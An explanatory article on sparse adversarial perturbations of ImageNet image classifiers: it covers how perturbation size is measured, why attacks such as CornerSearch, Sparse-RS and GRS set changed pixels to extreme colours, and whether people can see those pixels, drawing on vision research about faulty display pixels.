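# Can people see sparse adversarial perturbations? Human judgement of small changes in ImageNet images

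## What a sparse perturbation is and what it means to see one

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "goldfish" or "fire engine". Much of the research on classifiers uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes ImageNet as a recognition task with 1,000 classes. Researchers usually scale each photograph to a fixed size first, often 224 by 224 pixels, which is 50,176 pixels in total. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so at that size the classifier receives 150,528 numbers. Suppose someone changes the colours of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the picture, and the classifier's answer switches from the right label to a wrong one. Would a person notice those 50 pixels?

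This case is typical of current research. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces such an attack and uses ImageNet pictures of this size. The attack may change 20, 50 or 100 pixels, each to any colour that the image format can hold. The limit on the number of changed pixels is called the pixel budget, written k. The same budget covers a larger share of a smaller picture. In CIFAR-10, another standard collection, pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels, so 50 pixels make up almost 5% of the picture.

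An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong answer. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer a broader definition that includes any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. They point out that most of the literature uses the term for a small change to an input that the model had handled correctly. Carlini and Wagner credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing adversarial examples in image classifiers. In that early work the altered picture typically looked identical to the original, which is one reason many people still take "adversarial" to imply "invisible".

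A perturbation is the difference between an altered image and the original, δ = x′ − x, where x is the original image as a list of numbers and x′ is the altered version. A sparse perturbation changes only a small share of the pixels, as in the opening case. A dense perturbation changes nearly all of them, each by a little. In an extreme dense example from 2016, Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet classifier misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, the smallest change the image format allows.

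### Four distances

Researchers describe the size of a perturbation with one of four numbers. Write δ₁, δ₂, … for the changes to the individual colour values, on a scale where 0 is the lowest possible value and 1 the highest. Then:

- L0 distance: the number of entries for which δᵢ ≠ 0
- L1 distance: |δ₁| + |δ₂| + …, the sum of the absolute changes
- L2 distance: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), the Euclidean length of the change
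- L-infinity distance: max |δᵢ|, the largest single change

L1 and L2 are p-norms, given by the formula (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p), and L-infinity is the limit of that formula as p grows. L0 is also called a norm, but it is not a proper one, as Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) note in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. Halving every change in a perturbation halves the L1, L2 and L-infinity distances but leaves the L0 distance the same, because L0 only counts the pixels that changed. A pixel that goes from black to white adds as much to it as a pixel that moves by one step out of 255.

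The table shows how much the four can differ for three perturbations of a 224 by 224 picture. The calculations assume that every value can change by the full stated amount.

| Perturbation | Pixels changed | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 black pixels turn white | 50 | 150 | 12.2 | 1 |
| Every colour value in the picture moves by 8/255 | 50,176 | 4,722 | 12.2 | 0.031 |
| All three colour values of 50 pixels move by 8/255 | 50 | 4.7 | 0.38 | 0.031 |

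Turning fifty black pixels white produces practically the same L2 distance as slightly shifting every pixel value in the photograph. It also produces the same L0 distance as barely changing fifty pixels, although each value moves about 32 times as far when black turns to white.

The L1 distance measures the total change to an image, not how that change is distributed, although people often treat it as a stand-in for sparsity. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) examines this difference. Its main ImageNet experiments allow a total L1 change of 20, which an attack could reach by moving 20 colour values across their entire range or about 637 values by 8/255 each. To distinguish such cases, Shirian and colleagues keep the total fixed and vary a magnitude cap, which limits how far any single value may move. Zhong and colleagues also warn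 that limiting L1 does not guarantee a sparse result, and they use L0 for that reason.

### Pixels or colour values

L0 hides a further ambiguity, because papers disagree on what an "entry" is. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count pixels. With i running over the pixels and j over the three colour channels, their distance is

Σᵢ maxⱼ 1[δᵢⱼ ≠ 0],

where the bracket equals 1 if channel j of pixel i has changed and 0 if it has not. The maximum means that a pixel counts once, whether one of its channels has changed or all three. Carlini and Wagner follow the same rule, on the grounds that a limit which lets an attacker alter one colour plane and not another would make little sense.

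*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) measures a perturbation by the number of colour values it changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 colour values, and the attack may alter each one independently, so a changed pixel can count as one, two or three changes. Zhong and colleagues explain in a footnote that a budget of 120 pixels is equivalent to 360 colour values.

So a reader who sees "k = 150" has to find out whether it refers to pixels or colour values. If it refers to colour values, the attack may have changed anywhere from 50 to 150 pixels. Perturbations with the same L0 distance can also look different. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) counts colour values and constructs two perturbations with an L0 distance of 288. One alters all three channels of 96 scattered pixels, and the other alters only the red channel of 288 scattered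 pixels.

### Two senses of "maximal"

Descriptions of sparse attacks often mention that each pixel changes by the maximal amount. That can mean either of two things.

A change to a pixel can be full-range, which means that each colour channel is set to its lowest or highest possible value, usually 0 or 255. With three channels, this gives eight possible colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta and cyan. These are the corners of a cube that contains all colours, with one axis per channel. Croce and Hein named their attack CornerSearch because it tries all eight at every pixel. The size of the change depends on the starting value, so a red value of 120 can fall by 120 or rise by 135. The rules in *Propose with the Gradient* and similar work also allow every colour in between, but attacks tend to use the corner colours anyway, because an attack that can change only a few pixels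 needs a large effect from each.

It can also mean that every altered value moves up or down by exactly the magnitude cap. With a cap of 8/255, a common choice for dense attacks, the red value of 120 becomes 112 or 128. Each pixel again has eight options, but they are now the corners of a tiny cube centred on the pixel's original colour. Croce and Hein search these small cubes as well as the full one.

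Both senses of "maximal" can appear in a single paper. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that goes through the pixels one at a time and tests only the two extreme changes in each channel, plus or minus the cap. It is designed to run either under such a cap or, like some earlier sparse attacks, without one. "Maximal" is accurate in both settings, but the experimenters choose the limit in the first and the image format sets it in the second.

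Attacks can also fall between these extremes. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) describes a version of the SparseFool attack in which an adjustable limit keeps each value within a chosen distance of the original, from a few steps to the entire range. All of these attacks are called sparse because the term refers only to how many pixels change, not how far each one moves. Two sparse perturbations with the same k can therefore differ enormously in how easy they are to see.

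### What "visible" can mean

People who disagree about whether a perturbation is visible are sometimes answering different questions. At least four are in use.

One test of whether people can see a perturbation is whether they can tell the altered image from the original when both are on the screen. The user study in *IAP* (2025), a paper on adversarial patches (attacks confined to one region of the picture), used this test. Each of 28 participants looked at 20 pairs, each with one altered and one clean picture, and said whether the left one, the right one, both or neither looked adversarial. Gilmer and colleagues call a change "indistinguishable" if observers can't detect it in this kind of comparison. They prefer that word because it makes the comparison with the original image explicit, and they allow for degrees of indistinguishability.

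Seeing a perturbation can mean noticing the change without the original for comparison. In one study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which concerns dense attacks on models that handle both pictures and text, participants labelled 50 images, half of them altered, as "perturbed" or "clean". The images appeared in random order, and participants had to rely on their idea of what an untouched photograph looks like. Their position is closer to that of the person Sen and colleagues call the inspector, who screens images before they reach the classifier. Sen and colleagues concede that a real inspector may never have the original.

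Seeing a perturbation can mean suspecting that the picture has been tampered with. In *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human studies of attacks that may alter an image in any way, people judge whether an image is authentic or modified. Gilmer and colleagues have a matching category, the "non-suspicious" input, which only has to pass for a real one. Suspecting tampering overlaps with noticing a change, but either can happen without the other. A viewer may see a bright speck and put it down to dust or a faulty sensor. Croce and Hein liken sparse attacks to failed pixels and to dirt on a windshield. A viewer may also find a picture vaguely wrong without being able to point to anything in it.

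By far the easiest test for a sparse perturbation to pass is whether an observer can still name the object, since changing 50 or so pixels rarely stops anyone from recognising a cat. Gilmer and colleagues call a change that passes this test "content-preserving". A picture could pass it and fail all the other tests. Sharif and colleagues measured whether people put small altered pictures in the right category. Sen and colleagues objected that people notice small changes to a normal-sized image well before they change their minds about what it shows.

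Detection means noticing that an image has been altered or that it differs from another one. Recognition means still naming the object in it correctly. When a paper describes its images as "imperceptible" or "visually similar", it helps to check whether the term refers to detection or recognition and, if it refers to detection, whether the observers had the original for comparison.

A third term, the just noticeable difference, comes from experimental psychology and means the smallest change that an observer reports seeing under a stated procedure. To measure it for a sparse perturbation, an experimenter can fix which pixels change and vary only how much they change. Sen and colleagues did this by having each participant start with the original photograph and use the arrow keys to increase the change step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different. Participants could return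 to the original at any time.

The definition includes the procedure because the procedure can affect what people notice. Those participants knew that a change was coming, could return to the untouched image and could take their time. Someone who sees the finished picture without warning might miss a change well above that threshold. The threshold is also specific to one person, one photograph and one set of pixels, so a single visibility limit for sparse perturbations would have to be averaged over many of each.

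### Why people disagree

The argument that sparse perturbations are invisible relies on how few pixels they change. If 99.9% of a photograph is untouched, it seems natural to call the change small. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that researchers often cite sparsity as a desirable property for imperceptible perturbations. *SparseFool* (2018), by Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, takes roughly the view that very sparse changes are either imperceptible or so few that they hardly matter, while less sparse changes become conspicuous.

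Croce and Hein argue that when an attack may use any colour, the pixels it changes are easy to spot because their colours are usually quite unlike those of their neighbours. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) similarly criticises methods that control how many pixels change but neglect how much they change. Cinà and colleagues also call L0 perturbations "clearly visually distinguishable", but they describe the belief that adversarial examples are supposed to escape the human eye as "a common misconception". In their view, a sparse attack is meant to test whether a model fails when only a few of its inputs change, and it makes no difference to that test whether people can see the changes.

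## Why sparse attacks push pixels to extreme values

The one-pixel attack was partly an attempt to make perturbations harder to see. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) argued that no earlier method could guarantee an imperceptible change, so they tried to alter as few pixels as possible. Their attack changes a single pixel, with no limit on how far its colour can move. They tested it against AlexNet, an early neural network, using 150 ImageNet photographs scaled to 227 by 227 pixels. It succeeded on 16.04% of the photographs by changing about 0.002% of the pixels in each.

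That success rate is out of date, but Su and colleagues' measurement of how far pixels moved is still relevant. On average, a successful attack on AlexNet moved each colour channel of the chosen pixel by 158 levels out of 255. A mid-grey pixel can't move that far in either direction. Su and colleagues had limited the number of pixels the attack could change, which led to very large changes in colour.

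### The corner argument

A pixel budget limits how many pixels an attack can change but not how much it can change each one, so a larger change to a chosen pixel uses no more of the budget. Under a limit on L1 distance, doubling a change would use twice as much of the budget.

Whether a larger change also helps the attack depends on the classifier. A classifier gives every possible label a score and returns the label with the highest one. The margin, m, is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the others, so an attack succeeds once m falls below zero. The gradient contains a slope for every colour value in the picture, which is the rate at which the margin rises as that value increases. For a single pixel with slopes g and colour changes v, a linear approximation of the change in the margin is

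Δm ≈ g_R·v_R + g_G·v_G + g_B·v_B.

On a scale from 0 to 1, a channel with current value x can change by anything from −x to 1 − x. The three terms don't affect each other, so the attack can minimise each one separately. Each term is a straight line, so it is lowest at one end of this range. The best value for the channel is 0 if the slope is positive and 1 (255 in the image file) if it is negative. An intermediate value is equally good only when the slope is zero.

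The pixel therefore ends up at one of the eight corners of the colour cube, and the signs of the three slopes determine which one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calls this colour the "best-response corner".

Here is an example with invented slopes. The pixel starts out yellow-green, with red at 153, green at 204 and blue at 51.

| Channel | Value now | Slope | Best value | Change | Predicted effect on the margin |
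|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.6 | −0.05 | 1 | +0.4 | −0.020 |
| Green | 0.8 | +0.02 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.016 |
| Blue | 0.2 | +0.01 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.002 |

The attack turns the pixel pure red, and the predicted fall in the margin is 0.038. A colour halfway between the old one and pure red would lower the margin by only 0.019 and use just as much of the pixel budget. If a magnitude cap kept every value within 8/255 of the original, the predicted fall would be about 0.0025, and the attack would need around 15 pixels like this one for the same effect.

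The same sum can also help to decide which pixels to change. As a side effect, the linear approximation favours pixels whose colour will change most, other things being equal, because the predicted gain depends on how far each value has to move as well as on how steep the slopes are. Suppose two pixels both have the slopes in the table, but one is already reddish, at (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), and the other is close to cyan, at (0.1, 0.9, 0.9). Turning the reddish pixel pure red has a predicted gain of 0.008, while turning the cyan one pure red has a predicted gain of 0.072.

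An experiment in *SparseFool* (2018) suggests that often only the image format stops these changes from growing larger. It adapted an older attack to look for sparse perturbations and at first let colour values go below 0 or above 255. That attack fooled the VGG-16 network on almost all of the ImageNet pictures while changing 0.037% of the pixels on average. Clipping the values back into the permitted range reduced the success rate to 13%.

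### Corners in practice

CornerSearch, the 2019 attack by Croce and Hein, sets pixels to corners of the RGB cube without using gradients. It tests the corners one pixel at a time and records how far each change shifts the classifier's scores towards another label. It then combines changes from among those that shifted the scores most, increasing the number until the label changes.

Croce and Hein tested the attack on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. It succeeded on 93% of the 89 pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, changing a median of 50 pixels. SparseFool succeeded on all 89 but changed a median of 101 pixels.

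Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sparse-RS* that CornerSearch has to run the classifier 401,408 times on a 224 by 224 picture, once for each of the 8 corner colours at each of the 50,176 pixels, before it combines any changes. Their own attack instead starts with random pixels in random corner colours. It then repeatedly swaps some of them for others, keeping a swap only if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake. They use the full range of colour on the intuition that larger changes should lead to a wrong label sooner, and they describe the resulting perturbations as "indeed visible".

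One comparison shows that the corner argument isn't enough to make a strong attack. It included a simple method that follows the argument almost literally. The method finds the pixel with the largest gradient, sets each of its channels to 0 or 255 according to the sign of that channel's slope, and repeats until it reaches the pixel limit. When this method changed 50 pixels, a standard ResNet-50 (a widely used image classifier) misclassified 39.6% of the ImageNet test pictures. The figure was 95.8% for Sparse-RS, which chose corners at random and used no gradient. Sparse-RS could try up to 10,000 versions of each picture, which certainly helped, but it also checked whether each change had worked.

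### Why a full change breaks the approximation

Checking matters because the gradient describes the margin only near the pixel's current colour. In the example above, the slope for green was +0.02 at a value of 0.8. It may be quite different at 0.4, and different again at 0. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* puts a bound on the resulting error. If λ is the fastest rate at which the slopes can change as the pixel's colour changes, then

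|Δm − (g_R·v_R + g_G·v_G + g_B·v_B)| ≤ λ(v_R² + v_G² + v_B²)/2 ≤ 3λ/2.

The last step holds because no channel can change by more than 1.

The predicted gain is proportional to the size of the change, while the bound on the error grows with the square of that size. If every change shrinks to 8/255 of its original size, the predicted gain becomes about 32 times smaller and the bound on the error about 1,000 times smaller. An attack that changes every pixel by a tiny amount can therefore rely on the gradient much more than one that moves a few pixels across the whole range.

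For the yellow-green pixel, the squared changes add up to 0.84, so the error could be as large as 0.42λ. The bound guarantees a lower margin only if λ is below about 0.09.

The paper compares the gradient's predictions with the measured effect of changing a pixel, but it doesn't estimate λ. It uses images that an attack had worked on for almost 1,000 steps without success. On five ImageNet classifiers, the best-response corner was actually the best of the eight in 15 to 23% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a corner picked at random. At randomly chosen locations, the attack accepted changes to the best-response corner 1.06 to 1.22 times as often as changes to a random corner.

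The gradient predicted colour better on the small CIFAR-10 images. On nine models from a public robustness benchmark, the best-response corner was right in 26 to 36% of cases. But on two models trained specifically against sparse attacks, it did no better than chance.

On ImageNet, the sign of the gradient gives only a slight edge in choosing among the corners, at least for images that an attack has already failed to fool for a while. The figures also don't show whether some colour inside the cube would have worked better than any corner. Under the linear approximation none could, but a curved margin can have its lowest point anywhere. A variant of the attack that spent a quarter of its steps adjusting the colours of pixels it had already chosen was no stronger, which is some indirect evidence that little is lost by staying at the corners. Corners seem to be a default that takes little computation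 and is hard to improve on, though nobody has shown that they are the best colours.

The predictions were least accurate for the pixels with the largest predicted gains. On one ResNet-18, changing a pixel in the top 0.1% by predicted gain should have lowered the margin by 0.074 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.020. On a ResNet-50, the predicted change was −0.079 and the actual change was +0.053. The pixels with the steepest slopes were also the ones where the slope changed most as the pixel's value changed.

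The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), avoids this problem by using the gradient only to suggest changes. The gradient influences which pixels GRS tries and sets their colours, but GRS keeps a change only if the true margin falls. Without that check, a standard ResNet-50 still classified 27.3% of the test pictures correctly after a 50-pixel attack, compared with 3.3% with the check.

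### How many pixels an attack needs now

The same paper gives current figures for robust accuracy at three pixel budgets. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly and the attack fails to break. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

One of the five models is a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. The other four had adversarial training, meaning they learned from altered pictures as well as clean ones. This training was meant to protect them against dense perturbations with a magnitude cap. Two come from Salman and colleagues, one from Wong and colleagues, and one, a more recent design called XCiT, from Debenedetti and colleagues. The table gives the robust accuracy after an attack by GRS.

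| Model | 20 pixels (0.04% of the image) | 50 pixels (0.10%) | 100 pixels (0.20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 17.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained (Salman) | 10.5% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (Salman) | 20.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (Wong) | 16.9% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| XCiT-S12, adversarially trained (Debenedetti) | 44.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

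Changing 20 pixels is enough to fool a standard model on most photographs, and changing 100 is enough on nearly all of them. These figures slightly overstate the classifier's robustness. If a picture counts as broken when either GRS or an older set of three attacks succeeds, the standard ResNet-50's accuracy falls to 15.0%, 2.0% and 0.3%.

Croce and colleagues had already reported an error of 95.8% for their ResNet-50 in 2020, with fifty pixels changed. That is a robust accuracy of 4.2%, though they used a different sample of pictures.

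Training against dense perturbations did little to protect the ResNets from sparse attacks. At 20 pixels, the robust accuracy of the two adversarially trained ResNet-50s was within about three points of the standard one's. XCiT was much more robust, but its accuracy still fell to 14.5% at 100 pixels. These comparisons are rough because robust accuracy also counts as errors the images a model misclassified before the attack, which lowers the scores of models that were less accurate to begin with.

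### Nothing in the objective concerns visibility

Such a picture has 20 to 100 altered pixels, usually in the strongest colours a screen can show. GRS keeps a change if it lowers the margin, and Su and colleagues scored each candidate for their ImageNet attack by the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. Neither calculation includes how the picture looks, so neither attack favours less noticeable changes.

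Attackers can include the size of the change in the attack's objective. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) describes an attack of this kind that changes five pixels in CIFAR-10 images. The average change was 19.39 levels per channel, compared with 123 to 145 for the one-pixel attack on images of the same size. Attacks can also often succeed without full-range changes. Shirian and colleagues found that L1 attacks on standard models kept a median of 97% of their success under magnitude caps of 32/255 or less.

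Without a term like that, an altered pixel blends in only by chance. A black pixel may disappear in a deep shadow, or a white one in snow, but most of a typical photograph consists of muted, intermediate colours that none of the eight corners will match.

The attack also chooses locations by how much changing a pixel lowers the margin, whether that pixel is in clear sky or gravel. In the ImageNet animal pictures that *SparseFool* examined, the altered pixels tended to gather around important areas such as the head, although in many cases they also spread to other parts of the image. A viewer trying to identify the animal is also likely to look at the head.

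## How the eye picks out one wrong pixel

Screen makers dealt with single wrong pixels long before researchers studying adversarial attacks did. A faulty display can have a dot that stays white, black or the wrong colour whatever the picture is, and manufacturers wanted to know which of these faults their customers would notice. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2010), a technical report on pixel defects from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), reviews experiments up to 2005 and older research on how people see small spots. Altered pixels in an adversarial example look much like faulty ones, except that there are usually 20 to 100 of them and the background is a photograph.

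### How large a pixel looks

The size of a pixel's image on the retina depends on the pixel's width and on its distance from the viewer. Vision scientists combine the two into the visual angle,

angle = 2·arctan(s / 2d),

where s is the width and d the distance. They measure small angles in minutes of arc (written ′), which are sixtieths of a degree. On a desktop screen with pixels 0.25 mm wide, seen from 60 cm, one pixel spans about 1.4′. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is then 5.6 cm wide and spans a little over 5 degrees. *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition* (2020) assumes a coarser screen with 80 pixels per inch, also at 60 cm, on which a pixel spans 0.0303 degrees, or 1.8′.

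The usual limit of visual acuity is about 1′, the width of the gaps in the smallest letters that a person with normal vision can read on an eye chart. A pixel on an ordinary desktop screen is slightly larger than the finest detail most people can make out. Pixel size varies a lot between screens, and ISO gives a range of 0.05 to 0.40 mm for single-user displays, or about 0.3′ to 2.3′ at 60 cm.

All of these are screen pixels, while an attack changes image pixels. Each image pixel matches one screen pixel only when the software shows the picture at its original size. Many phones and laptops with high-density screens draw each image pixel as a block of four or nine screen pixels, which cancels much of the effect of the smaller screen pixels. Software that enlarges or shrinks a picture may also blend an altered pixel with its neighbours.

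### Why a spot below the acuity limit can still show

Acuity is the ability to tell two details apart, which is harder than detecting a single spot. Stars appear far smaller than 1′, but people can see them because they are much brighter than the surrounding sky. ISO reports that in good conditions people can detect spots as small as 0.5′, which is also about the spacing of the most densely packed cones, the eye's colour-sensitive receptors.

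The eye's optics blur every point of light, so a very small spot reaches the retina as a slightly larger and fainter one. The visual system then pools signals from neighbouring receptors. For small spots close to the threshold of visibility, the result is Ricco's law:

I × A = k,

where I is the intensity of the spot, A its area and k a constant. If a spot becomes half as wide, its area falls to a quarter and it needs four times the intensity to remain just visible. An experimenter named Yoshitake confirmed this relationship for bright faulty pixels on a black screen.

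According to ISO, the zone over which the eye adds up brightness in central vision is at least 0.5′ wide and at most 2′ to 3′. Contrast is the difference in light between a spot and its background, divided by the background's light. If the spot fills only part of the zone, its contrast shrinks in proportion. The rough calculation in the table uses the widest zone, 3′, and treats it as a square, so it probably understates how visible the pixels are. It also assumes a typical screen, where white is about 4.6 times as bright as mid-grey in emitted light.

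| Viewing conditions | Width of one image pixel | Black pixel, contrast after averaging | White pixel on mid-grey, contrast after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mm pixels at 60 cm | 1.4′ | −23% | +83% |
| The same picture enlarged four times | 5.7′ | −100% | +360% |
| 0.05 mm pixels at 30 cm | 0.57′ | −3.6% | +13% |
| 0.25 mm pixels at 3 m | 0.29′ | −0.9% | +3.3% |

According to ISO, the smallest brightness difference people can perceive under normal conditions is about 1%. By that standard, a black pixel is easily visible at a desk and borderline from across a room, while a white pixel on mid-grey might just be visible even at that distance. Zooming in makes either one obvious.

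The table also shows that a black pixel can remove at most 100% of the background's light, while a white pixel can add several times that amount if the background is dark. ISO uses this to explain why a bright faulty pixel on a black screen is easier to see than a dark one on a white screen.

The 1% figure follows from Weber's law, that the smallest visible difference is a fixed fraction of the brightness to which the eye has adapted. The law holds above about 10 candelas per square metre, which covers most screens in normal use but not the darkest parts of a picture. ISO warns against applying it to a whole scene at once, because the eye can detect such small differences only within a narrow range around the brightness to which it has currently adapted. A spot that is clear against one part of a picture may therefore be faint or invisible against another.

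Much of the evidence on spot size and background brightness comes from H. R. Blackwell's experiments, published in 1946. His data contain more than 400,000 observations, according to HDR-VDP's *Metric fitting results*, a page that compares a program for predicting visible differences with older measurements. Observers looked for discs of light on plain backgrounds, and in one part of the study each disc could appear at any of eight positions. The smallest disc was 3.6′ wide, about two and a half times the width of the desktop pixel. Applying these results to a single pixel therefore requires extrapolating with Ricco's law.

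### Brightness and colour

According to ISO, a small spot can stand out through light-dark, red-green or blue-yellow contrast, and the strongest determines whether people see it. The eye has about the same resolution for light-dark and red-green contrast. Its resolution for blue-yellow contrast is much coarser because the cones that respond to blue light are at least 6′ apart, and there are none in the central third of a degree of vision. A 1.4′ pixel fills only about 6% of a square 6′ wide.

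This affects how visible the eight corner colours are. *GreedyFool* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard weights for converting colour to grey level: 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue. With those weights, the corners compare with a mid-grey background of 127 as follows.

| | Black | Blue | Red | Magenta | Green | Cyan | Yellow | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
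| Grey level | 0 | 29 | 76 | 105 | 150 | 179 | 226 | 255 |
| Difference from mid-grey | −127 | −98 | −51 | −22 | +23 | +52 | +99 | +128 |

Magenta and green are at corners of the colour cube, but they differ from mid-grey in brightness only about a sixth as much as black or white do, so they have to stand out mainly by their hue.

ISO concludes that, for practical purposes, the colour of a faulty pixel affects how visible it is only by changing its brightness contrast. *Luminance-Model-Based DCT Quantization for Color Image Compression* makes a similar assumption about fine detail and leaves colour errors out of its model.

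Experiments on faulty pixels suggest that this is slightly overstated. Ho, Foley and Mitra (2006), in *Visibility and annoyance of LCD defective sub-pixels of different colors*, simulated a pixel whose red, green or blue sub-pixel had failed. They placed it at a random position in an image with a plain grey or textured surround, then asked people whether they saw a defect, where it was and how annoying it was. Green defects were the easiest to detect, then red, then blue. The order stayed the same when Ho and colleagues plotted detection against brightness contrast, so differences in brightness can't fully explain it.

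### What people notice on faulty screens

Strik's study of phone displays, summarised by ISO, found the same order. Users noticed faulty green sub-pixels, red ones were almost invisible to non-experts, and most viewers couldn't see blue sub-pixels that had gone dark. Experts had a significantly lower detection threshold than everyone else. Users always noticed a defect that covered two or more neighbouring pixels, which is relevant to attacks that change clusters of pixels. However, Strik didn't control the lighting or screen brightness well enough to give a numerical threshold.

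Swinkels and colleagues ran a better-controlled follow-up with bright pixels on a black background. Their equation predicted the threshold from pixel size and background brightness, and its predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.996. The equation is reliable only for conditions like those in the experiment, where young adults with normal vision looked at a single pixel in a known place on a plain background. ISO calls this the worst case for hiding a defect and expects uneven backgrounds, reflections and glare to raise the threshold.

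Mustonen and Lindfors asked people to rate the visibility of defects on a nine-point scale. All types of defect were visible on a black background, but on a white one, all were close to imperceptible when they covered 0.02% of the screen or less. These ratings are weak evidence that the smallest attacks on ImageNet pictures are nearly invisible on light backgrounds, because each point is an average over only five people and the percentage refers to an entire screen. On a screen with a million pixels, 0.02% is 200 pixels, whereas an attack that changes 20 pixels of an ImageNet picture covers 0.04% of it.

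The same researchers found that defects made reading less comfortable once they covered 0.01% of a black screen or 0.6% of a white one. As the defects increased, people first noticed them, then became less comfortable, and then read more slowly. People might therefore still notice 100 altered pixels on a white background, even though these make up only 0.2% of an ImageNet picture.

### A formula for the smallest visible change

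Attack papers often use a much simpler estimate. If the background around a pixel has grey level I, on a scale from 0 to 255, the smallest visible change is

- 17·(1 − √(I/127)) + 3 levels, for I up to 127
- 3·(I − 127)/128 + 3 levels, for I above 127

This gives 20 levels on black, 3 on mid-grey and 6 on white. Changes are easiest to see on mid-grey and hardest on black.

The formula comes from image compression. Chou and Li (1995), in *A perceptually tuned subband image coder*, wanted to remove information that viewers wouldn't miss. Wang, Tran and colleagues (2019) explain Chou and Li's model in *A JND-Based Pixel-Domain Algorithm and Hardware Architecture for Perceptual Image Coding*. The background level is a weighted average over a 5-by-5-pixel square. The eight nearest neighbours each count twice as much as the outer sixteen, and the middle pixel doesn't count. Chou and Li chose the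 two curves to approximate the results of experiments with observers. The constants 17 and 3/128 are defaults, and both should rise as viewing distance increases.

Later papers haven't always copied the formula accurately. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) and *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) both leave out the "+3" for dark backgrounds. Without it, the threshold falls to zero as the background approaches 127 and jumps to 3 just above 127, which makes no sense as a description of vision. Liu and colleagues keep the "+3" but replace the average with the brightest value among the pixel and its eight neighbours.

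Wu, Shi and Lin (2019), in *A Survey of Visual Just Noticeable Difference Estimation*, illustrate the dark end of the curve by brightening the middle of a black patch. Viewers couldn't see an increase of 5 levels and could hardly see one of 15 even when they stared at it, but most viewers easily saw an increase of 30. This fits a threshold of around 20. However, the change covered a whole region, and the formula has no term for the size of the changed area.

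That omission matters a lot for a single pixel. Suppose the threshold is 3 levels for a mid-grey patch large enough to fill the eye's 3′ summation zone. A 1.4′ pixel fills 23% of the zone, so by Ricco's law it would have to change by about 13 levels to be visible. From 3 metres away it would have to change by about 330, more than the entire scale. If an attack with a magnitude cap moves one pixel by 8 levels, the change is visible according to the formula but below the corrected threshold for someone at a desk. A pixel that turns from mid-grey to white changes by 128 levels, which is visible at a desk with or without the correction.

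Wu and colleagues also note that pixel-by-pixel models can't account for how sensitivity varies between coarse and fine patterns. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses a model that gives each degree of fineness its own threshold. In one direction, the threshold for the finest pattern is about three times that for the most visible one. An isolated pixel contains patterns of every fineness, so neither method directly gives a threshold for it. Sen and colleagues avoided the problem by having people adjust sparse changes in the actual photographs.

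The formula also leaves out colour and covers only the effect of background brightness. Chou and Li used a separate term for texture, which attack papers don't always include.

### Clear sky and foliage

Masking is the loss of visibility that a change suffers when its surroundings are textured or varied. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Haar-Wavelet-Based Just Noticeable Distortion Model for Transparent Watermark*, give the constants for Chou and Li's texture term:

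g·(0.0001·I + 0.115) + 0.5 − 0.01·I,

where g is the largest difference in brightness across the pixel in any of four directions. The model uses whichever threshold is higher, this one or the one for background brightness.

The next table applies the model to a white pixel in two invented settings, a clear sky with a grey level of 180 and darker, uneven foliage with an average grey level of 90.

| | Clear sky | Foliage |
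|---|---|---|
| Background level, I | 180 | 90 |
| Largest local difference, g | 0 | 60 |
| Threshold from background brightness | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Threshold from texture | below 0 | 7.0 |
| Size of the change to white | 75 | 165 |
| Change divided by the higher threshold | 18 | 23 |

The model predicts that the white pixel is easier to see in the foliage than in the sky. Texture raises the threshold, but the leaves are also darker, so turning a pixel white there is a larger change. No texture can raise the threshold above about 33 levels, so the model can never predict that a white pixel on a mid-grey background is invisible.

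In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, observers were much less likely to detect a faulty pixel of any type when its surround was textured. Liu and colleagues changed a square of 3 by 3 pixels by 100 levels, which was easy to see in a smooth area but difficult to recognise in a textured one.

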